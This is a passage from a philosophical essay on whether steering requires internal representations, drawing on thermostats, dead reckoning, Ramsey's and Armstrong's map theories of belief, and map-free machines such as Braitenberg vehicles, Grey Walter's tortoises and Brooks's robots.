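# Whether Steering Requires Internal Representations

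## Steering, feedback and representation: the terms of the question

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, and a navigator keeps a ship near a chosen track. Both correct for disturbances, such as cold weather or wind and current, but only the navigator consults a chart. The question of whether steering requires internal representations is about which systems must contain something that functions like a chart, and which can steer by responding only to present signals. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind, but much of the evidence comes from control engineering, robotics, psychology and neuroscience. Those fields use "representation" in several senses, so some apparent disagreements about the answer are disagreements about what the word means.

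A system steers when it acts to reach or keep some condition, its target, despite disturbances. The target may be a temperature, a compass heading, a running mouse or a nest, and the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the point with a thermostat whose job is to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They treat that range as something set by an observer, who might be a designer with a specification or a biologist with a hypothesis about an animal's evolutionary history. The range need not exist as a physical part of the system.

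### Control with and without feedback

Most of the steering discussed here works by feedback control, in which the measured result of an action helps to set the next action. Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013), an entry in the international standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, describes a cycle of measuring the controlled quantity, comparing it with a reference value, and adjusting it toward that value. The set point is the value at which a controller holds its quantity, such as 20 °C for a thermostat. An error signal is one that varies with the gap between the present condition and the target. A thermostat switches the furnace on when the gap is large enough and off once the room has warmed.

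This cycle doesn't require information about why the room cooled. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) compares the thermostat with a device that would have to measure the many things that affect the temperature, such as sunlight through the windows. Measuring the temperature itself is a much better plan, and it also handles causes that no designer thought of, such as an open door.

Open-loop control means acting without checking the result. A simple toaster heats for a fixed time whatever the state of the bread. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, give the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably too fast for signals from the eye to reach the muscles in time to change it, so the snake has to aim correctly before it moves. This matters for the question of representation because a system that cannot correct itself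 on the way must have everything it needs at the outset.

Feedback can itself cause errors to grow. Rosenblueth and his co-authors imagine a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots when the light turns. The overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the machine swings back too far, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. A designer can reduce this problem by making the controller anticipate. Anticipation can be very simple, though. Many industrial controllers respond to how fast the error is changing, which in effect extends its present trend a little way into the future, and they do this without any description of the thing they control.

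The navigator also works in a closed loop, but feedback arrives only at long intervals. *The American Practical Navigator*, the US government's manual for the profession, describes the method in its chapter *Dead Reckoning*. The navigator starts from a fix, a position obtained from an outside source such as landmarks, stars or satellites. The navigator then draws a line on the chart from the fix in the direction of the ordered course and marks where the ship should be after an hour, which at 15 knots is 15 nautical miles along the line. When the next fix arrives, the navigator compares it with the mark. The offset measures the combined effect of current, wind and bad steering, and the navigator uses it to correct the course.

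One of the manual's worked problems shows how much the plot helps. The captain wants to travel along a line of 095°, a little south of east, at 12 knots through the water, while a current of 2.5 knots sets toward 170°. The helmsman must steer 083.5°, north of the intended line. Pointing the bow along 095° would put the ship about 2.4 nautical miles off the line after an hour. The estimated position becomes less certain without new fixes. If a fix is accurate to half a mile and the error can grow by two miles an hour, the navigator following the manual draws a circle around the estimated position, with a radius of 2.5 miles after one hour and 4.5 miles after two, and looks for hazards anywhere inside it.

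### Three things a system might represent

The pencil marks and the printed chart show three different things. The intended track shows the target. The printed coastline, depths and hazards show the surroundings. The dead-reckoning line shows the effects of the ship's own actions by marking where a given course and speed will put the ship.

A system may have one of these without the others. The helmsman on the same ship has a target, an ordered heading of 083.5°, and can hold it with a compass and no chart. The thermostat is similar, because its dial sets a temperature but nothing in the device describes the walls, the weather or how much ten minutes of furnace heat will warm the room. A navigator who had lost the chart could still draw the dead-reckoning line on blank paper and read off the direction and distance back to port. That line would record only the ship's own movements, not its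 surroundings. Biologists call the equivalent in animals path integration. The light-chasing machine may need none of the three in stored form, because the light itself supplies the signal that turns the machine toward it.

Much of the dispute about representation comes from arguing about one of these subjects and drawing a conclusion about another. If a robot reaches a lamp with no stored plan of the room, then this task doesn't require a map of the surroundings, but the robot may still have a set point. Conversely, even if the number on a thermostat's dial represents a target, it is not evidence that a homing animal has a map.

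Targets also differ from the other two in how they can be wrong. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, remark that representations of goals can occur independently of the state of the world. If the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 15 °C, the setting is not wrong, and the mismatch starts the furnace. But a mark on the chart that puts the harbour five miles from its real position is wrong. So a state that specifies a wanted condition and a state that records where the wanted thing is need separate treatment, although both are called a "representation of the goal".

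### Inner states, memories and maps

A minimal notion of representation has three conditions, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state in terms of information in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An inner state must bear information about some property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The navigator's estimated position meets all three. It depends on the ship's course and speed, the navigator turns away when the estimate nears a charted rock, and the next fix may show that the ship was somewhere else.

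Two examples in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) show why a definition of representation might require more than information. On the most permissive view, a person's heart rate represents that person's excitement simply because the two vary together. In the second example, someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet activity in that system still depends on the object's position as reliably as before, so a definition based only on information cannot count the case as an error. Some philosophers nevertheless do without the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) bases its account on exploitable information and a causal role in behaviour.

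The thermostat is an awkward case for the minimal notion. Many older models contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as it warms and works a switch. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the furnace depends on it. If a hot lamp is beside the strip, the furnace stays off in a cold room, which looks like error. Müller, in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), resists the conclusion that the strip is a representation for the system, because we may say it represents something for us without that making it represent anything for the system. One could reply that the furnace responds to the strip whether or not anybody is watching. The neutral word for an inner state that reliably responds to some condition is "detector", and philosophers have proposed stricter tests to decide which detectors are representations.

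Three claims about a system, each stronger than the last, are easy to confuse. The first is that it has an inner state, which is almost trivial, since even a compressed spring has one. The second is that it has a memory, meaning that some inner state depends on what happened earlier. The third is that it has a map, meaning that it stores how places lie relative to one another.

An improved thermostat shows that a controller can have a memory that is very unlike a map. Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 0 °C. The controller supplies 400 watts for every degree of error, which is how far the room is below the set point of 20 °C. The room settles at 16 °C, where the four-degree error produces 1,600 watts, exactly what the room loses. It gets no warmer because a smaller error would produce less heat. FBSwiki's *Introduction*,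 from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, gives the standard remedy, integral action, in which the controller also keeps a running total of past errors and adds heat in proportion to it. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops growing only when the error reaches zero. By then the total alone produces 2,000 watts, which is what a room at 20 °C loses.

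The total this controller stores varies with the weather, although the device has no outdoor thermometer. On a day when the outside air is at 10 °C, the total would settle at half the value. One could therefore argue that it represents the heat loss. It is not a map, however, because a single number has no parts that could be related to one another as places are. On a chart, the distance between two marks corresponds to the distance between two harbours, so a navigator can measure a course between harbours even if no ship has ever sailed between them. Psychologists who ask whether rats or bees have a cognitive map are asking about this further ability.

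### Purpose and models in 1943

Much of the later argument goes back to two publications from 1943. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable in science by describing how an object's behaviour relates to its surroundings, deliberately leaving out its inner structure. They defined purposeful behaviour, in the strict sense, as behaviour controlled by the margin of error between the object and its goal. A target-seeking torpedo therefore has intrinsic purpose, while a clock has none, however orderly its movement, because it moves toward no final condition. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict an enemy aircraft's position for anti-aircraft gunners. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik used the same kind of device in *The Nature of Explanation*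 (1943) to illustrate his proposal that thought translates outside events into inner symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into action or expectation. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations as the tide does. Craik called anything that shares the "relation-structure" of a process in this way a model of it. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives before choosing one.

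The two proposals are compatible. The 1943 paper defines feedback by behaviour, so a system could satisfy the definition with or without an internal model. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also included prediction. An amoeba merely follows its source, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, but they did not say what inside the cat produces that path. Craik did propose a mechanism, but his argument for it is conditional. He described what an organism could do if it had a model, and said that modelling was the only way of predicting then familiar in the physical sciences. This leaves open whether every animal that steers well uses a model.

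### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can establish what would count as a representation and expose the mistake of inferring a map from an inner state, but it cannot establish what is inside an ant. Because the builders of a machine know all its parts, a single machine that reaches its target without a stored map refutes the claim that reaching such a target always requires one. An animal may still do the same job in a different way.

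Theorems cover every system that meets their assumptions, including systems that nobody has built or dissected. Their weak point tends to be how they define a model. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* argues that one published definition would apply to a bicycle's suspension spring, because the spring's length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel. Thobani asks that a model also make predictions that can guide behaviour, which is closer to what Craik had in mind.

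Experimenters can compare two steering rules in living animals by finding situations where the rules lead to different paths, for example by moving an animal to a new place and watching which way it heads. Such a test can eliminate a rule, but it is less good at identifying the mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same path. Brain recordings measure the mechanism directly, but a pattern of activity that reveals an animal's location to a scientist may have no influence on where the animal goes. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish information that a brain could use from information that it does use. Showing that a brain uses information generally takes an intervention. For example, when experimenters altered activity in MT, a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's visual cortex, the monkey's judgements about the direction of moving dots changed.

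## Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong on beliefs as maps by which we steer

Fourteen years before Craik wrote about small-scale models, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1903–30) compared a belief with a map to explain how belief bears on action, a problem he had approached in two earlier papers. In 1973 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the comparison in a theory that identifies the mind with the brain. Both men were writing about believers, and neither set out to show that everything that steers must have a map, though the phrase "maps by which we steer" can easily suggest it.

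### A chicken and a crossroads

Frank Ramsey's simplest example of a belief involves no map. In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with the philosopher G. E. Moore, he allowed that one might say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning merely that it leaves such caterpillars alone because of unpleasant experiences with them. In this sense of "belief", the mental side of the belief is part of the chicken's behaviour. Ramsey thought a pragmatist account might well be right for such cases. On that account, the behaviour counts as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous because it is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. If they are, the belief is true and abstaining saves the chicken from illness; otherwise the belief is false and the chicken misses a meal for nothing.

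Frank Ramsey then turned from the chicken to his main interest, beliefs that people express in words or images. He denied that any one action always follows from holding such a belief. The belief may lead to no action at all unless other conditions hold.

Those conditions include what the believer wants. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey had started from the theory that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they desire. Godfrey-Smith, in *Materialism, Then and Now*, stresses that Ramsey offered this theory as a useful approximation and made it quantitative by letting belief come in degrees. On this model, a person weighs each good or bad outcome by how strongly they expect it and takes the action with the best total.

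In one of the paper's examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right, and sees a man across the fields who would know. How far the traveller would go out of the way to ask him measures the traveller's confidence. Suppose that taking the wrong road would add an hour to the journey. Someone whose degree of belief in the chosen road is p expects to lose 60 × (1 − p) minutes by not asking. If the longest detour the traveller would accept is 15 minutes, then 60 × (1 − p) = 15, and p is 0.75. If it is six minutes, p is 0.9. The calculation assumes that the traveller wants only to save time. Someone who also enjoyed talking to strangers might cross the fields while quite certain of the road, so the detour would not measure that person's confidence.

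### Particular facts and general rules

In *General Propositions and Causality*, which he wrote in 1929, Ramsey called a belief of the primary sort "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains, a primary belief is one without "all" or "some" in it, such as the belief that the bridge is north of the village.

Ramsey had trouble treating generalisations as maps. He had earlier treated "all men are mortal" as a very long conjunction of the form "this man is mortal, and that man is mortal, and so on". If there is no limit to the cases, a map that showed them all would be infinite. He argued that this would not be a map, because nobody could take it in or steer by it, and the journey would be over before the traveller needed its remoter parts.

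Ramsey concluded that someone who accepts an unrestricted generalisation has adopted a rule for judging new cases: if I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal. Such a belief combines assent to a general sentence with a habit of forming particular beliefs. A harbour pilot can believe that pale water is shallow without having a picture of every pale patch in the world's seas. The pilot has a habit of judging any pale water ahead to be a shoal, and then steers around it.

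A rule is neither true nor false, yet people argue about generalisations and seem to contradict one another. Frank Ramsey's answer was that a rule has no negation, but another person can refuse to adopt it. In one of his examples, someone says that eating a pie will cause a stomach-ache and a companion disagrees. They differ in how strongly they expect a stomach-ache, supposing the pie is eaten, and each can try to convert the other. *Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) describes how one side can win such a dispute. If one person's rule is to regard every F as a G, and another's is to regard every F as a non-G, they will form opposite beliefs about the next F, and one of those beliefs will be false.

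He treated judgements about causes in the same way. *Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* points out that he offered this as a psychological analysis of what people do when they make such judgements, not as a theory of what causation is. So on his account even human believers steer partly by something other than a map, as the pilot does when he relies on his habit about pale water as much as on the chart.

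### Armstrong in 1968 and a gardener who wants the rain

Armstrong arrived at the map comparison differently. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he defined a mental state as, primarily, a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He left it to science to find out which states of the nervous system do this. His chapter on belief, near the end of the book, is short, and he considered it thin himself. There he took perceptual beliefs as basic and compared them, taken together, to a map of the surroundings. Beliefs about things out of sight, such as Julius Caesar, extend this map.

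The definition does not fit well with the map. An intention to stand up tends to produce standing up, but it is hard to name anything that a belief about Caesar tends to produce. Roderick Chisholm in 1951 and Peter Geach in 1957 had already raised this problem against behaviourists, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle, the best-known British behaviourist, had written of a gardener's rain-expecting behaviour. Geach replied that nobody could recognise this behaviour without assuming that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A gardener who hoped to see it ruined would expect the same rain but act differently. Geach also recalled that Samuel Johnson once did penance in Uttoxeter market-place, and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. An observer would have to know that Johnson wanted to do penance to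 see that he expected rain.

Godfrey-Smith argues that this Chisholm–Geach objection counts against Armstrong as much as against Ryle. Armstrong could not answer it by saying that each belief has a typical effect that other states sometimes interfere with, because two people who both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland have no typical behaviour in common. Even if a quiz offered a million dollars for the right answer, a contestant with this belief might not give it, because she suspected a trick or thought that the money would corrupt her.

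Armstrong had tried to soften the definition for perception. A baby who can see the difference between a green block and a blue one can sort them if it wants to. Armstrong compared perceiving to acquiring a key to a door that one may never open. The comparison seems right, but accepting it means giving up the definition, because having a key does not tend to make someone open the door.

### How a map and a desire produce an action

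The comparison of beliefs to maps works better when desires are included. Suppose two men in a riverside village believe that the only bridge is a mile to the north. A farmer who wants to cross the river walks north, while a debtor who wants to avoid the toll-keeper on the bridge walks south. They act in opposite ways on the same belief, so the belief has no characteristic behaviour. But anyone who knows the belief and what each man wants can work out where each will go. If both men came to think that the bridge was south of the village, the farmer would walk south and the debtor north. The belief therefore determines which route each man's desire leads him to take.

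The same account applies to degrees of belief. Suppose there is also a ferry three miles to the south, and a rumour that a flood has carried the bridge away. If the farmer walks north and the bridge is standing, he walks one mile. If it is gone, he must come back and go on to the ferry, walking five miles in all. If p is his degree of belief that the bridge stands, his expected walk is p + 5(1 − p) miles, which is shorter than the three miles to the ferry only when p is greater than one half. The farmer will therefore turn south if the rumour lowers his confidence below one half, although his desire hasn't changed and he may still think there is a fair chance that the bridge is standing.

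This answers the objection by changing what has to be explained, from how one belief goes with one kind of behaviour to how a whole set of beliefs and desires goes with a whole pattern of choices. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Frank Ramsey had made this progress decades before Armstrong wrote, and that introducing degrees makes the problem easier, despite the added complication.

It does not, however, reduce belief to behaviour. A man who walks north may want the bridge and think it is to the north, or he may want to avoid it and think it is to the south. Observing more of his choices will rule out many such combinations. Frank Ramsey imagined someone with the power of the Almighty offering a subject choices between entire courses of the world, to reveal how the subject ranked them all. But even then, as the philosopher Ed Elliott has argued, the subject's choices need not match his inward ranking,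 since he may again suspect a trick.

By 1973 Armstrong had largely accepted the change. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* he cited Frank Ramsey's phrase and held that a belief moves the believer to action if suitable desires are also present and dominant. The book's conclusion divides beliefs much as Ramsey had. Beliefs about particular matters of fact are structures in the believer's mind that map reality, including the believer's own mind. The basic elements of the map get their meaning from the believer's capacities to act selectively toward things of the relevant kind, as the baby can toward green blocks. General beliefs are dispositions, like brittleness. A brittle glass breaks when struck, and a believer who thinks that all pale water is shallow adds a shoal to the map on seeing pale water. A general belief may also link two parts of the map, so that one part comes to sustain the other.

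Ramsey and Armstrong differed on which beliefs belong to the map. Armstrong included the belief that something of a certain kind exists somewhere. Ramsey took his phrase "rules for judging" from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a bare statement of existence to a treasure map that doesn't show where the treasure is. It is hard to see how a map could hold such a belief, since every mark on a map must have a particular location.

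### Two readings of "map"

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two things the word might mean here. It might refer to the whole belief side of a person's belief-desire profile, as the expected-utility model describes it: everything the person takes to be so, and how confidently. Or it might refer to picture-like structures inside the believer that have a particular combination of meaning and causal power, and that the believer uses to steer. He suggests there may be room for both.

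Only the picture-like reading requires particular structures in the head. A profile is correct if it fits the person's choices, including those the person would make in other circumstances, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices. Describing the farmer as having a degree of belief of 0.7 in the bridge leaves open whether his brain contains anything that resembles the river. The picture-like reading also requires the inner structures to affect what the person does. If the farmer and the debtor each have an inner mark for the bridge, shifting that mark should redirect both of them, even though one is heading for the bridge and the other away from it. Examining their brains could show that claim to be false even if the profiles still fit their choices.

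Armstrong's 1973 theory treats beliefs as inner structures made up of elements and relations. As a materialist, he took mental states to be states of the nervous system. Frank Ramsey is harder to place. *Truth and Probability* describes a person's desires and degrees of belief without committing to any mechanism. In *Facts and Propositions*, though, he described a belief as words joined in the mind and accompanied by a feeling of assent, which is a claim about what goes on inside the believer. His sentence about maps can be read as a claim about inner structures or as one that leaves the mechanism open.

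Weatherson's *Belief* (2024) describes two baseball fans who make the same choice by different kinds of reasoning, a difference that a profile can leave out. Bet A pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year. Bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, takes it as given, and sees at once that B can't do worse than A and may do better. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also takes B. Weatherson insists that neither kind of reasoning is a simplified version of the other. If we ignore the small chance that some other team won both times, B is the better bet for Mack as long as his confidence in 2004 is above five-sixths. If B's payout were closer to $50, he might therefore switch to A, while Sully would still choose B. A profile fitted only to the choice they actually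 made would not distinguish the two men.

For Weatherson, believing something means being willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. The map by which a person steers is therefore whatever they take for granted at the time, which depends on what they are trying to do. Weatherson grew up in Melbourne, where most cars carried a street directory called the Melways. It was excellent for driving but nearly useless for hiking, because it left out many trails and showed almost nothing of the slope of the land. A sensible person changes maps when the task changes. Someone reading about a minimum price for alcohol may predict its effect with a simple supply-and-demand graph, but drop the graph when considering a three-year electricity contract for their own business.

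Weatherson once took this to show that belief is by nature relative to the believer's interests. He now thinks the argument fails, and his counterexample is a character called Stubbie, who takes the Melways on hikes although he knows he shouldn't. Stubbie is irrational, but he really is steering by that map and has the corresponding beliefs. So the relation between maps and interests is mainly about how people ought to believe. Weatherson still holds, with less confidence, that when an ordinary person changes maps to suit the stakes, the change of interests is itself a change of belief and not merely the cause of one.

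### Maps and sentences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept that a typical believer has an inner representation with the same content as the belief. They disagree about its form. One well-known proposal is that it resembles a sentence. In their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson develop the alternative that a person's beliefs are parts of one large map-like whole.

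The difference between a map and a list of sentences shows when a belief changes. Moving the bridge half a mile north on a map changes its distances from the village, the ferry and everything else on the map at once. Someone who kept the same information as a list of sentences would have to find and revise each one that mentioned the bridge. A map also has no obvious smallest part that makes a claim by itself, as a simple sentence does. The map comparison fits the way people who learn where the bridge is seem to acquire many beliefs at once, most of which they never put into words.

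Elisabeth Camp, in *Thinking with Maps* (2007), argues that the contrast between maps and language is real but easy to exaggerate. Maps, like sentences, combine reusable parts by rules. A church symbol can go anywhere on the map, and each position gives a different, intelligible claim. A creature that thought in maps could therefore think systematically without anything like a language. But maps express some kinds of content poorly. It is awkward to draw that the treasure is either on this island or on that one, and harder still to draw that every island has a spring. Frank Ramsey excluded similar beliefs from his map for a different reason, so it is doubtful that a map could ever contain everything a person believes.

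### Content from success

None of this explains why a state of the farmer is about a bridge. In the 1990s J. T. Whyte, D. H. Mellor and David Papineau developed an answer, now known as success semantics, from Frank Ramsey's remarks about the chicken. They held that a belief is true in exactly the conditions that would guarantee the success of the actions based on it, whatever desire lay behind them. The farmer's walk north to cross the river and the debtor's walk south to avoid the toll-keeper both succeed if the bridge is to the north, so the content of their belief is that the bridge is to the north.

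The word "guarantee" causes difficulty because the farmer also needs the bridge to be standing and the path to be open. Requiring his other beliefs to be true as well relies on the notion of truth that success was supposed to explain. A defender may reply that the conditions for all of a person's beliefs have to be worked out together, so the theory has to explain the whole profile, as with the Chisholm–Geach objection. The theory also needs a separate account of what desires are about, because an action succeeds when it brings about what the agent desired.

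The chicken is a simpler case in one way, because Frank Ramsey described it in terms of usefulness, not desire. His account even allows the chicken to be wrong, as when it avoids a harmless caterpillar that looks like the poisonous sort. But the content of its belief is imprecise. Avoiding the caterpillars would be just as useful if they carried a parasite instead of poison, so nothing in the habit picks out poison in particular. The habit has only one use, while a person who believed the caterpillars were poisonous could use that belief in many ways, such as to warn a child or kill rats. Each use would succeed under slightly different conditions, and together they would narrow down what the belief is about.

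### Whether the chicken has a map

If every belief is a map that the believer steers by, it doesn't follow that everything that steers has such a map, just as the fact that every chart is an aid to navigation doesn't show that every ship that arrives had a chart. That conclusion requires the further premise that whatever steers does so by means of beliefs. The thermostat is an obvious counterexample to this premise unless we say that it has beliefs. We can say so if "belief" means only a description that fits the thermostat's behaviour, but then its map is just such a description and isn't evidence of any structure inside it.

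The chicken looks like a better candidate for the extra premise, since Frank Ramsey was prepared to say in 1927 that it has a belief, and in 1929 he called beliefs maps. But he used "belief" differently in the two papers, so the two claims together don't show that the chicken has a map. By his later standard, its state is not one. The state concerns a kind of caterpillar and not the position of any particular one, so its nearest human counterpart is a general belief, such as "if I meet one of these, I shall treat it as poisonous." That belief is a rule, and the chicken has only half of it, a habit of acting. It assents to no general sentence, and nothing in the example shows that it forms a belief about each caterpillar it meets before turning away.

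The habit does require a memory, since the chicken would eat the caterpillar if it had never been ill. But a change in how readily it pecks at a certain pattern of stripes would be enough, and that is no more a map than the improved thermostat's running total. Success semantics also requires little structure. The theory specifies the conditions under which the behaviour succeeds, and these would be the same whether the chicken's brain held a detailed picture of the farmyard or a single altered connection.

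Abstaining is in any case a poor test, because the chicken doesn't have to go anywhere. Suppose instead that it wants grain on the far side of the cabbages, finds its usual path blocked, and takes a new route around. A record of where the path, the cabbages and the grain are would explain the detour. But the chicken could also get there by following the smell of the grain and turning aside at obstacles. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to remove the smell.

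## Machines that steer with no map of their target

It would be hard to remove the smell of grain from a farmyard, and harder still to list everything in a chicken's brain. A machine is easier to examine because somebody chose its parts. This makes possible a short argument against the claim that steering always requires a map:

1. This device reaches its target reliably, despite disturbances.
2. We know all its parts and what each one does.
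3. None of the parts is a map of the target, meaning a stored record of where the target is.
4. Therefore, a system can steer to a target without having a map of it.

One such device is enough to refute the claim, since the claim covers everything that steers. But the third premise needs checking, because even a very simple machine can contain a map. *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition* (Keijzer, 2002) quotes a description of a robot that Christopher Longuet-Higgins made to move around on a table. It had no electronics and couldn't sense the table's edge. A piece of sandpaper in the shape of the table lay under its baseplate. As the robot travelled, its main wheels drove two small wheels that shifted the paper, so their position on the paper matched the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel met a ridge at the end of the paper, it closed a circuit and rang a bell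 for someone to rescue the robot. If someone lifted the robot and put it down a foot to the left, the paper would not shift, and the bell would then ring in the wrong places.

### A vehicle that turns toward a lamp

Imagine a small vehicle with two wheels, each with its own motor, and a light sensor at each front corner. The left sensor drives the right motor, and the right sensor drives the left. Both motors also get a little constant power, so the vehicle creeps forward even in the dark. With a lamp to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left. The turn slows as the two sensors receive more equal amounts of light.

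Suppose the vehicle turns through half the angle between its heading and the lamp each second. If it starts 40° off, it is 20° off after one second, then 10°, then 5°. If someone knocks it back to 30° off, it continues to 15° and 7.5°. The halving is a fair simplification. Rañó's *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3* showed that the turning rate at any given place varies with the sine of the angle between the heading and the direction in which the light increases fastest. With the rate set so that small angles halve each second, a vehicle starting at 40° would be 20.6°, 10.4° and 5.2° off after one, two and three seconds.

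Suppose the lamp is five metres away, 10° to the vehicle's left, and someone carries it round to 60° on the right. The vehicle turns right, and the angle falls to 30°, then 15°, then 7.5°. It makes no detour to the lamp's old position, so no fixed record of that position controls it. The test doesn't rule out a stored position that the vehicle continually updates by sight, because that would produce the same behaviour.

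Covering the lamp distinguishes a vehicle that stores the lamp's direction from one that doesn't. If someone covers it while a vehicle with no memory is pointing 10° away from it, both sensors go dark, the turn stops, and the vehicle creeps straight ahead, missing the lamp by almost 90 centimetres. A vehicle that had stored the lamp's direction could complete the turn. The test works only if the lamp is covered before the vehicle points straight at it, because after that either vehicle would reach it.

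Replacing the lamp with an equally bright one in another corner has the same effect as moving it there. The vehicle cannot distinguish one lamp from another, so its target is any sufficiently bright light. If both lamps are on, at equal distances and 30° to either side, the sensors receive equal light and the vehicle heads for the gap between them. It stores no choice of lamp, but if it drifts slightly to one side as it gets close, it will turn toward the nearer one.

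Only the wiring stays the same throughout these tests, and it would be the same if there were no lamp in the room. It determines how the vehicle responds to light but contains no information about where the light is. The difference between the two sensor readings depends on the lamp's direction and serves as an error signal, but it disappears when the lamp is covered. Whether such a signal is a representation is a separate question, which philosophers have also asked about the steam-engine governor.

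### Braitenberg's vehicles and Grey Walter's tortoises

The vehicle is a version of one that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. He showed that small changes in wiring can greatly change behaviour. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the lamp, and an observer might call it afraid. If each sensor drives the opposite motor, the vehicle rushes at the lamp and looks aggressive. If light slows the motors instead of speeding them up, the uncrossed vehicle turns toward the lamp and stops facing it, which looks like love. Braitenberg expected people who could not see the wiring to use such psychological words and to credit the vehicles with more machinery than they had.

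*Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality* describes a real vehicle that a group in Zurich has since built for high-school students. Rañó's analysis qualifies the first premise. The crossed vehicle has no stable resting point and tends to keep wandering, so it can reach a lamp but not stay there. The slowing version can stop at the lamp if the designer makes the wheel speed fall to zero where the light is strongest.

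The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built light-seeking machines in Bristol in the late 1940s to test whether complex behaviour could come from rich connections among a few elements rather than from a large number of them. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland used Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to work out what these "tortoises" did. Walter traced his first idea of building a goal-seeking machine to a wartime conversation with Kenneth Craik, although the tortoises contained nothing like Craik's small-scale models. Each had one photoelectric cell, which always pointed in the same direction as the driving wheel, and two vacuum tubes in place of nerve cells.

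Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, gives the rules that connected light to the motors. In the dark, the steering motor ran at full speed and the drive motor at half speed, so the tortoise moved in loops while its eye swept round the room. A moderate light stopped the steering and put the drive at full speed. The wheel usually stopped at an angle, so the tortoise gradually curved away until it lost the light. The steering then started again, and after nearly a full turn the eye found the light with the tortoise in a better position. Strong light turned the steering on at half speed, and the tortoise veered away before reaching the lamp. When there were two equal lights, the sweeping eye met one before the other, so the tortoise, unlike the cross-wired vehicle, didn't head for the gap between them.

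If the tortoise's shell touched an obstacle, a switch connected the output of the second tube to the input of the first. The two tubes then oscillated about once a second, and the tortoise butted and turned until it was free. It couldn't respond to light while this went on. The oscillation continued briefly after the contact ended, which Walter described as a short memory of the obstacle. This memory recorded only that contact had occurred, not where.

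The tortoises provide good evidence for the first premise when the task is reaching a light, but poor evidence when it is staying charged. Time-exposure photographs, with a candle on the tortoise's back to trace its path, show Elsie, the second one built, finding its way into a lit hutch. Holland concludes, however, that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the straight run home in a BBC newsreel. Walter also intended the tortoises to recharge themselves. As the battery weakened, the amplifiers would become less sensitive, so the lamp in the hutch would attract the tortoise to the charger instead of repelling it. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked, and Walter admitted that most tortoises left to themselves would run out of power.

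### Office robots and a robot cricket

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence. The usual design had a robot sense its surroundings, model them, plan with the model and then act. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided the robot into parallel layers, each connecting perception to action. Müller explains in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that the units of a layer are essentially simple reflexes, in which sensor signals pass through logic gates to a fixed response. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. The wandering layer can ignore obstacles because the avoidance layer deals with them.

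Brooks reported that his robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. A stored plan soon goes out of date there because people move chairs and close doors. A robot that keeps checking its surroundings has no plan to correct. Brooks described such a robot as "a collection of competing behaviors" (quoted in *Brooks and a robot having a hug*, 2013) and held that only the observer attributes a central representation to it.

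Brooks's thesis was narrower than his title. He wrote that representation was the wrong unit of abstraction for the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems. William Rapaport, in his teaching notes *Brooks*, observes that this leaves room for representation in language, reasoning and memory. One of the layers Brooks planned to add would even build a map. The office robots therefore support the claim that much competent movement needs no map, but a later theorem about agents that achieve a wide range of many-step goals limits how far that claim extends.

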